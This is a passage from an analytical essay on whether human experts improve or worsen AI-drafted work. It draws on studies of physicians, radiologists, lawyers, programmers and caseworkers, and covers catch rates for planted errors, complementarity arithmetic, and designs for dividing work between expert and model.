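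The trial compares wrong advice with good advice and has no condition without advice. A physician who misses a difficult diagnosis after reading a wrong suggestion might have missed it anyway, so Qazi and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from deference and how much from the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a condition without advice. They were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI advice than with none, so wrong advice can cause errors as well as fail to prevent them.

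### The stages at which correction fails

A low catch rate doesn't show what the experts did wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people using a coding agent to write short Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

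In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not expose it.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in 71 tasks with a hidden defect. The last column of this table applies the same stages to the woman's chest X-ray, where a shadow was described as new in the draft because the model had compared the wrong films.

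| Where the checking ended | Tasks | What it would look like with the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing beyond the required check | 6 | The radiologist signs after a glance |
| Looked in the wrong place | 28 | Studies the shadow on today's film but never opens the older ones |
| Produced the evidence without grasping it | 5 | Opens the film from eight weeks ago but doesn't realize what the same shadow means |
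| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | Changes "new" to "unchanged" and leaves the diagnosis of pneumonia |
| Fixed the defect | 28 | Redoes the comparison and recommends a CT scan |

Participants missed or failed to fix 43 of the 71 defects, and in about two-thirds of those cases their checks didn't target the actual defect. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as asking the agent whether its code was right, and in five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. Telling these participants to "check carefully" would probably have helped little, since they were already checking.

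Results varied greatly between tasks. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged gym classes when one began just as another ended. An overall catch rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant.

High confidence was not a reliable sign that the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so these figures don't prove that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the remaining defects.

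Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of defects, up from 28%, while still doing some extra checking in about 92% of tasks. They seem to have learned to check better, although practice and a suspicion that the tasks contained traps may also have contributed to the improvement.

### Would real experts do better?

One objection is that participants in experiments have little reason to try. The Greek teachers were marking an imaginary student, and the median teacher finished the whole survey in 7.2 minutes. One of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low stakes and that they would check a serious one more. A physician with a real patient, enough time and a license at risk might read the same wrong advice more critically. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance*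 that common ways of evaluating clinical AI often don't show when it is useful to clinicians.

Experts catch more errors than beginners but still miss many. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a similar pattern in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

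Highly trained people may also be less inclined to defer to the model. Medical Economics reports that they are the most likely to override algorithms, which fits what Agarwal and colleagues saw in radiologists. An expert who defers less would miss fewer of the model's errors but also reject more of its good advice.

The best evidence from real clinics for the objection is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. The researchers tested whether physicians' notes differed when the chatbot had assisted, and could hardly tell them apart. If physicians had been copying the chatbot's assessments, its influence should have been visible in their notes. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the physicians. The trial also planted no errors, so it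 can't show what physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

More effort and motivation don't reliably help people notice AI errors. Beck and colleagues paid some participants a bonus for accuracy and found no consistent effect, although a small bonus is a poor substitute for professional responsibility. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Shi and colleagues found that spending much more time did not consistently make people more accurate. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 12.5 minutes per case and had been trained to question AI.

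Experts at work are probably less vigilant than participants in experiments, because they encounter errors less often. In the physicians' trial, half of the altered group's recommendations were wrong, as were two-thirds of the agent's first attempts in the programming study. A professional who uses a good model may see dozens of sound drafts between errors, and Kuang's usability evaluators were already accepting suggestions with hardly a pause by their fifth session. Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

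The catch rates from these experiments may not apply to a hospital or a law firm, but it would be rash to assume that their experts do much better. A hospital could measure its own catch rate by planting errors in a few draft reports a week during normal work and having a second radiologist remove any that the first missed before the report reaches the patient's doctor.

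## Comparing the expert and the model together with each alone

An AI draft can improve an expert's work even while the expert makes the draft worse. Take the law firm from the invented test with planted errors. Its lawyers reached the right conclusion in 70% of memos with no draft, 90% with a sound draft and 45% with a faulty one. If those rates stay fixed, the comparison depends on how often the model is right:

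| Sound drafts (model alone) | Lawyers alone | Lawyers correcting drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 67.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 70% | 81% |
| 90% | 70% | 85.5% |

In the last row, the firm would have got 90% of memos right by using the drafts unchanged, but it gets 85.5% right after the lawyers correct them. The corrections lower accuracy overall, even though the result is still better than the 70% the lawyers get right alone.

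### What complementarity requires

If $A_H$, $A_M$ and $A_{HM}$ are the accuracies of the expert, the model and the two together, complementarity means that

$$A_{HM} > \max(A_H, A_M)$$

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Other researchers call the same result *synergy*, and use *augmentation* for the weaker result in which the pair beats the expert but not the model.

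The pair beats the model when the expert fixes more errors than they introduce. With $p$ for the share of sound drafts, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ for the expert's accuracy on sound and faulty drafts, that condition is

$$(1 - p)\,q_0 > p\,(1 - q_1)$$

At the law firm, the lawyers and the model together outperform the model alone only if fewer than about 82% of drafts are sound. Below about 56%, the lawyers would do better alone, so there is complementarity only between those two figures. With a better model, experts have fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. These lawyers fix 45% of faulty drafts and spoil 10% of sound ones. If 95% of drafts were sound, spoiling just 2.4% of them would cancel the gain from fixing the faulty ones.

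It also matters whether the expert and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose an expert gets 80 of 100 cases right and a model gets 85.

| | All the model's errors are also the expert's | Five shared errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Only the expert right | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Most the pair could get right by choosing between the answers | 85 | 95 | 100 |
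| Disagreements to settle correctly to beat the model | impossible | 16 of 25 | 21 of 35 |

In the middle column, an expert who always followed the model would be right on 15 of the 25 disagreements. To do better, the expert needs some sign of which cases the model has got wrong. An expert who knows only that the model is usually right will follow it every time and score 85, the same as the model alone. Shi and colleagues' raters could have corrected the model on 12.7% of items, but they didn't because they had no such sign.

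An expert can gain by choosing between answers, and might also combine two half-right analyses into a right one. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an AI can provide little independent information. A radiologist and a model reading the same blurred film may well misread the same patch.

### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems were older, non-generative ones, so the results are now of historical interest, but the paper changed how researchers ask the question. The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026).

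Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. This allows researchers to pool results on different scales.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes, 420 papers |
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

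If scores follow a bell curve, the 2024 figures imply that the average pair scored higher than about 74% of people working alone, but higher than only about 41% of the scores from whichever of the two, person or model, did better alone.

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people alone beat the AI, the pair beat both, with a *g* of +0.46. When the AI alone beat people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of screen for different tasks, had both results:

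| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause, which is that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who is better than the AI can match the baseline by ignoring it, but someone who is worse has to set aside their own judgment to do so.

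The result also depended on the kind of task. The pair did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to decide between fixed options (−0.27), and slightly better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Correcting a draft involves both kinds. For example, a radiologist correcting an X-ray report edits the text and also decides whether a shadow is new.

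The negative average needs careful interpretation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. The baseline is also rather harsh, because researchers choose the expert or the model, whichever did better, after seeing the scores. This favors whichever was lucky, and a hospital has to choose before it knows which will do better.

The 2026 analysis makes it harder to attribute the result to older AI. But only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so more than 90% of them can't show whether people improved on the AI's own performance. The analysis also combines measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality, and it covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that are no longer current. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data behind the average,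 and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the older experiments, which gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

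| Conditions in the older experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | +0.12 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 |

Of the four estimates, only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero, and the +0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes. No experiment randomly varied feedback, so the difference could come from something else about the studies that provided it. If the explanation is right, it is a problem for work such as radiology, where the true diagnosis may emerge months later in another department.

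### Doctors, GPT-4 and both together

Several medical trials report results for the physician alone, the model alone and the two together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 with their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know the source of an answer gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. They also graded answers from GPT-4 alone.

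Later trials changed the task, the training or the interface:

- *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gave 92 physicians five cases about what to do next for a patient, such as whether to treat, test or wait.
- *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested GPT-4o with 58 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed training in using AI.
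- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's, listed agreements and disagreements, and criticized each diagnosis. Chance decided whether the doctor or the AI answered first.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
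| *GPT-4 assistance* | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| *LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The AI alone has the highest score in every row. In the second row and the last two, the gap between the AI and the assisted doctors is small enough to be chance, so those trials are consistent with doctors slightly improving the AI's results, slightly worsening them or making no difference.

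The third row shows how much an AI can help, but it doesn't show that training works, because both groups received it. Everett and colleagues credit their interface for the improvement over the first trial, which used the same cases. That seems likely, but 39% of their participants used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first trial. Also, their "without AI" score comes from the answers doctors in the doctor-first group gave before seeing the AI's.

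The scoring probably favored the AI somewhat. In the trial about next steps, wrong statements lost no points and longer answers scored higher. A model can fill in every box on an answer sheet in seconds, while a doctor with an hour for six cases has limited time to write. Adjusting for length cut the benefit of AI from 6.5 points to 3.7.

Nobody knows why the physicians in the first trial gained so little from a model that scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial didn't test the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

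More direct evidence comes from radiology. Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. On average, only the history helped. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same image. If the radiologist and the model both mistake an overlapping rib for a nodule, treating the prediction as independent evidence makes the radiologist more confident in the error.

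The expert's answers can also influence the model's. When the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial entered their answers first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's input. This moves the pair toward the left-hand column of the earlier table, where their errors overlap and combining their answers gains nothing.

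Averages may also hide differences between doctors. AXIS Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* covers a study in which the effect of AI assistance varied between radiologists, so AI could have no average effect on a department while some of its radiologists improve and others get worse.

### When editing stopped helping

Whether the expert or the model performs better can change quickly. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* covers 83 studies published up to June 2024 and finds that generative AI did significantly worse than expert physicians. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, shows how the value of corrections changed as models improved.

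Of these comparisons, the closest to correcting a draft used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations with scoring criteria that 262 doctors helped write. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors who wrote replies unaided scored lowest, while those who edited replies from September 2024 models improved them. OpenAI found that doctors' edits no longer improved replies from the April 2025 models.

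A lack of improvement doesn't show harm. The test format was also unusual, since doctors don't usually answer patients in long chat messages. GPT-4.1, one of the two models that beat the doctors, also did the scoring. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's scores agreed with doctors' judgments about as well as doctors agree with each other, but that doesn't rule out a shared bias toward the way models write.

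HealthBench Professional, which followed in April 2026, uses doctors' own work questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with criteria that physicians developed for it, and a score that adjusts for the length of the answer. This addresses one of the weaknesses of the earlier trials. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these results:

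| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations, so the selection didn't obviously favor AI. However, OpenAI built both the test and the winning product. The product scored 10.9 points higher than the plain model, a gap more than twice the plain model's lead over the doctors. The performance of "the model alone" therefore depends on the version tested, and a hospital needs to test the one it would use.

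The Decoder reports no score for answers that doctors had edited. The test therefore gives newer evidence on how doctors compare with models, but not on how edited answers compare with those from doctors or models alone, which is the comparison that matters most for correction.

### Advertisements and legal research

In advertising, as in medicine, a mixture of human and AI work has done worse than AI alone. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes an experiment by business professors at New York University and Emory University on ads for beauty products. Ads made entirely by AI increased clicks by 19% in an online trial. Ads that human experts made and AI then edited did worse than the experts' unedited ads. However, people were almost a third less likely to buy when they learned that an ad was AI-generated.

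The experiment shows that the performance of an expert and a model together doesn't have to fall between that of the expert alone and the model alone. It is weak evidence about experts correcting AI, because the AI edited the expert's work. As Kahn points out, nobody tested the reverse order.

Kahn also reports a test by Vals AI in which lawyers scored 69% on legal research, ChatGPT 74% and the best specialized tool 78%. The test has no result for lawyers and AI working together. A litigator at the law firm Quinn Emanuel told Kahn that junior lawyers there now work this way, checking and editing AI drafts instead of writing memos from scratch.

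There may be exceptions. Kahn mentions an unnamed study in which doctors who saw ChatGPT's diagnosis first did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. But Everett and colleagues tested that order and found no such advantage over the AI alone.

### Does this mean removing the expert?

Goh and colleagues warn against concluding from their trial that we can stop paying experts to correct the model, even if the model alone beats the pair. The model wasn't working alone, because clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. GPT-4 had to interpret a tidy summary, without difficulties such as a patient forgetting to mention a new medicine.

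Some newer tests include more of this work. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, in which an AI agent must find and act on information in simulated health records, and a case counts as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had to diagnose simulated patients during a consultation. AI assistance raised the share of consultations with the right diagnosis among their top three from about 62% to 75%. That is good evidence for keeping the AI, but it doesn't show whether the AI would do as well without the physician.

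The trials are also far too small to reveal rare catastrophic errors, so a model that occasionally made them but was otherwise excellent would have scored very well. Everett and colleagues graded 30 answers from the AI alone, covering only six cases. Even if none of those answers had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could be almost 10%.

Rare diseases are a less convincing reason to keep the expert. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then tried again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior physicians improved from 58.7% to 83.3%. A second look may explain some of the gain, but the model's suggestions evidently included information the specialists lacked, which is possible because a disease that clinics rarely see can still be well described in textbooks.

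Unusual circumstances may be harder for a model. In the Pakistani trial, doctors outscored the AI in 31% of cases, and according to LUMS, the university whose researchers led it, these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. Some of the 31% is presumably luck, since two imperfect parties will each outscore the other sometimes, but the result suggests that their errors don't fully overlap. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* likewise reports that models improved when they received the pooled diagnoses of several doctors, so the doctors contributed useful information even when a model wrote the final answer.

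Some comparisons also make experts look worse than they would be at work. Medical Economics describes a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

A patient also needs somebody who can explain the diagnosis and answer for it, and the law may require a professional's signature. These are reasons to make a person responsible for the report, but not evidence that the person's edits improve it. If a radiologist's corrections introduce more harm than they remove, patients are worse off, even though it is clear who is responsible.

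Accuracy figures alone don't show whether an expert's corrections add harm. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, of which 50 are wrong, 5 of them dangerously so. A radiologist fixes 20 of the wrong reports, including 4 of the dangerous ones, but introduces errors into 30 that were right. The number of wrong reports rises from 50 to 60. If the new errors are all trivial, the number of dangerous reports falls from 5 to 1, and the hospital should keep the radiologist. If 5 of the new errors are dangerous, the number of dangerous reports rises to 6, and the radiologist has made the reports both less accurate and more dangerous.

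AI assistance can raise experts' scores without reducing the risk of harm. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, AI raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points, but graders rated 7.7% of assisted answers as potentially causing severe harm, compared with 7.5% of unassisted ones. A hospital could measure what its own experts add by keeping both the model's draft and the signed report for each case, having specialists grade them without knowing which is which, and counting dangerous errors separately.

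## Designing how the expert and the model share the work

A hospital that compares its signed reports with the model's drafts may find that its radiologists' corrections add very little. It can keep both the radiologists and the model and still get different results by changing who answers first, how much of the job the model does, who corrects the errors, or what appears on the screen.

### Who goes first

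An expert can start from the model's draft, or answer first and then use the model for a second opinion. Answering first protects the expert's independent view but saves little time.

The trial by Everett and colleagues compared these two orders. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors completed 108 cases, and in the doctor-first group, 43 doctors completed 146.

| Measure | AI first, compared with doctor first | 95% interval |
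|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 3.0 points higher | −1.7 to +7.6 |
| Final diagnosis and next steps | 8.9 points higher | +1.1 to +16 |
| Time per case | 57 seconds shorter (631 against 688) | not significant |

The overall difference could easily be chance, but the AI-first doctors did better on the decisions that affect a patient most. Answering first added little time. Leaving out six doctors who didn't follow the instructions raises the time difference to 92 seconds, so the extra time was between 9% and 15%. The AI-first doctors still had to enter the case and fill in the same answer sheet, which limited how much time they could save.

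The doctor-first group made good use of the second opinion. After reading it, doctors improved their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it the same in 83. The gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes a similar pattern among junior specialists who diagnosed cases and then saw a model's suggestions. When their first diagnosis was wrong, they corrected it 35% to 47% of the time, depending on the person. They occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion.

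The doctor-first group may have done worse on those decisions because people who have committed to an answer can be reluctant to change it. The AI's second opinion was also less independent, because the doctors had entered their own answers along with the case and the AI's list tended to repeat them. The trial can't separate these explanations.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) supports the second one. The researchers gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model analyzed the case alone, then again with a clinician's notes and an instruction to conduct its own analysis.

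When the notes came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of that gain came from copying the notes. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. Gemini 3 Pro's rate barely fell, while the rate for GPT-4o, an older model, fell 29.8 points. The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, and the models repeated an average of 32% of the ones physicians had rated potentially fatal.

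These exchanges were simulated, without live doctors, but they suggest an easy way to improve second opinions. The software can give the model only the case, in a new conversation, and then compare its answer with the expert's. If an expert does share notes, telling the model that the expert is unsure helps. In the three models Lopez and colleagues tested with such prompts, this recovered the accuracy lost to bad notes and kept the benefit of good ones. Sharing notes makes sense when the aim is to get the best possible answer from the model, but it defeats the purpose when the aim is to check the expert.

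The trial by Everett and colleagues probably flatters the AI-first order. The AI alone scored 87%, and nobody planted errors in its answers. Suppose that, compared with answering first, seeing a draft first makes an expert 4 points more accurate when the draft is sound and 20 points less accurate when it is faulty. If $p$ is the share of sound drafts, seeing the draft first is better only when

$$4p > 20(1 - p)$$

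which means that more than 83% of drafts are sound. If over one draft in six is faulty, the expert should answer first. The figures are invented, but the loss on faulty drafts can be large. Shi and colleagues' raters corrected far fewer of a model's errors after seeing its candidate answers.

A critique also leaves the first judgment to the expert. It doesn't save the expert any writing, so it suits work that a person has to do anyway, such as interviewing an applicant for benefits.

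### How much to hand over

When an organization has time to check only some of its work, a model that points to particular problems also influences what goes unchecked. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US program that helps poor households buy food. Caseworkers calculate each household's benefit, and an experienced reviewer can check it before the state pays. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, but states don't have enough staff to check every calculation.

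The simulation used real records of past errors to compare three arrangements. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks households by how likely they are to have an error, and reviewers search the riskiest files in chosen areas, such as earned income. With AI flags, a language model reads every file and points out specific discrepancies. In the combined arrangement, reviewers check the flags first, then search the unflagged files by hand, starting with the riskiest.

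| Arrangement | States brought below 6%, out of 27 (counting Washington, D.C.) |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Risk-based review only | 25 |
| Both combined | 26 |

Flags alone fall short because some errors leave no trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the AI has nothing to compare. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that the AI flags 80% of visible errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check, so flags remove at most 64% of the visible errors. In California, that was enough to reach the target with about a tenth of the staff time that risk-based review needed. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flags while the state was still above 6%, and only ordinary review could find the rest.

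Where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, risk-based review typically took about seven times as long. That figure should be read with caution because the AI is hypothetical and the assumptions favor it. Each flag takes 5 minutes to check, four in five flags are right, and an hour of checking corrects about 7.7 errors. Searching one part of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour of searching could clean up only three parts even if all six contained errors.

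The evidence supports combining the two more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of the saving. When Chohlas-Wood changed which kinds of error the AI could detect, flags alone brought between 14 and 27 states below 6%, while the combination brought between 25 and 27.

With the combination, reviewers who checked a flag about a household's wages did not search the rest of that file, so they would miss an unflagged mistake about its rent. This is one reason the combination narrowly failed in Washington, D.C., where it removed 55% of the error but needed to remove 57%. Also searching the unflagged parts of flagged files generally left more errors for the same staff time. Moving on to the next file is reasonable when errors are amounts of money that add up, but not when reading X-rays, where someone who has checked a flagged rib fracture still needs to look for a tumor.

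#### Sending experts only the disagreements

If an expert has already done the work, the model can redo it and an expert can review only the places where the two versions differ. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, propose this for tagging test questions. Their example is a 26-question physics test in which each tag links a question to a misconception it can reveal, such as the belief that metals are naturally colder than other materials.

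Experts had applied 76 of the 884 possible tags. GPT-5 applied 93 with high confidence, of which 41 matched the experts'. Only GPT-5 applied another 52, and only the experts applied another 35, so reviewing the disagreements would mean looking at 87 tags instead of 884.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether experts who review only these entries produce a better set of tags. The model also isn't necessarily wrong where its tags differ from an expert's. A program that predicted how 614 students answered the questions ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 78% of the time with GPT-5's high-confidence tags and 72% of the time with the experts' tags. Better predictions don't prove that the tags describe what students were thinking, but they are a reason to take the differences seriously.

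The main danger is an error that the expert and the model both make, because it never appears on the list of disagreements. Checking a random sample of the agreed entries can show roughly how common these errors are. If an expert checks 60 and finds no mistakes, the error rate among the rest is probably below 5%.

Experts can also spend their time improving the model's instructions instead of correcting its results. Five physics education researchers tagged the same five questions and explained their reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues added these examples to the prompt. GPT-5's figure was 73% before this change. Writing the examples takes the same effort whether the test bank has 26 questions or 26,000, although someone would still have to check that they suit the other questions.

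#### Handing over a stage

A third way to divide the work is by stage. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system, g-AMIE, that interviews a patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate agent checks each reply for advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reviews and edits both, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

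The test used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. It compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians working under the same ban on advice: nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and physicians with less than five years of independent practice. Supervising physicians with at least five years' experience reviewed the notes from all three. Independent raters preferred g-AMIE's interviews, notes and proposed plans to those of both groups on most measures, and the decisions after supervision were also better with g-AMIE.

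Supervising g-AMIE took less time than physicians had spent on whole consultations in earlier work. That doesn't show how much time the AI itself saves, because supervisors would save time if anyone else conducted the interview. The time supervisors spend editing g-AMIE's notes is better compared with the time they spend editing a nurse practitioner's.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally interview patients without advising them. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants often did better than the physicians, possibly because they were more familiar with this kind of interview. Dividing the work by stage suits tasks where gathering the facts takes most of the time and only a professional can legally make the decision. The physician still depends on the interview, because g-AMIE's note can't mention a new medicine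 if g-AMIE never asked about one.

### Who makes the repair

An expert who finds a fault can either edit the draft or say what is wrong and let the model revise it. A comment is often quicker to write than a correction, but the expert then has to check the new version.

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) tested two ways for a model to revise business briefs about public companies. They had 411 finance professionals compare AI-written answers to 520 questions, choose the best and comment on it. A model then produced one revised version using the comments and another using only the votes, which meant it had to infer what made the winning answer better. Another 100 professionals rated the results for 50 of the questions without knowing which version was which.

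| Version | Average rating (1–10) | Questions on which it rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original, the experts' favorite | 6.87 | 18 |
| Revised using comments | 7.33 | 22 |
| Revised using votes only | 7.29 | 10 |

Both revisions were better on average, but the written comments added almost no improvement beyond what the votes achieved. This may be partly because nearly a third of the suggested improvements were blank or no longer than five words. Comments led to better organization and more relevant detail, while the model was better at cutting unnecessary text when it worked from votes. It reduced one rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the version based on comments kept much of the padding.

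Revision raised the ratings of the weakest answers by up to 4 points and lowered the ratings of those that started at 9 or 10 by an average of 2.2. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because an answer that happened to get generous raters starts with a high score and is likely to fall whatever the model does to it. Even so, the original was the best version of 18 of the 50 answers, so revising every draft would have made many of them worse.

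The method takes little expert time. About seven experts commented on each question, spending two or three minutes each, or roughly 14 to 21 minutes in total. Ling and colleagues estimate that writing an answer from scratch takes 2 to 4 hours. But the professionals judged how useful the briefs seemed, not whether the figures were right. Ling and colleagues warn that revision can introduce invented facts and that the method isn't suitable for work requiring precise factual checks unless someone validates the result.

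Expert comments helped even less in Kumar, Zhang and colleagues' *When AI Gives Advice* (2026). The study used replies to 25 people who had asked an online forum for help with self-discipline. GPT-4o wrote some of the replies, and the others were the forum's top-rated answers. A model revised each reply either by finding gaps itself or by following comments from people who give advice at work, such as teachers, coaches and human resources staff. Raters with similar jobs generally preferred the versions the model had revised alone.

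Length is a serious problem for this comparison because raters may simply have liked longer advice. The forum's answers averaged 113 words. The model expanded them to 317 when it worked alone but only to 120 when it followed comments, because Kumar and colleagues had told it to keep those versions close to the original length. The comments did make the replies less sycophantic, which could matter more than a slightly higher rating for a person who needs to hear something unwelcome.

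Experts didn't edit the text themselves in either study, so the results can't show whether commenting is better than editing. They do suggest that comments are most worthwhile when the draft is weak and the expert has knowledge the model lacks. A comment such as "add more detail" gives the model no information it couldn't have inferred on its own.

### Who caught and fixed the errors in an X-ray laboratory

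Comment-and-revise also works on more than text. For *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept complete transcripts as one scientist and a team of Claude agents spent more than 50 hours at Brookhaven National Laboratory studying how tiny rods pack together in a thin film. Specialist agents ran the instrument, analyzed the X-ray patterns, chose where to measure next and plotted the results, while a lead agent passed on the scientist's instructions.

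An AI auditor then traced every correction in the transcripts. These are the totals for the three sessions, which contained 392 corrections:

| | Introduced the error | Caught it first | Reported the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 | 1 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 | 74 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 | 70 |
| Nobody identified | 36 | 0 | 101 |
| No fix needed | | | 146 |

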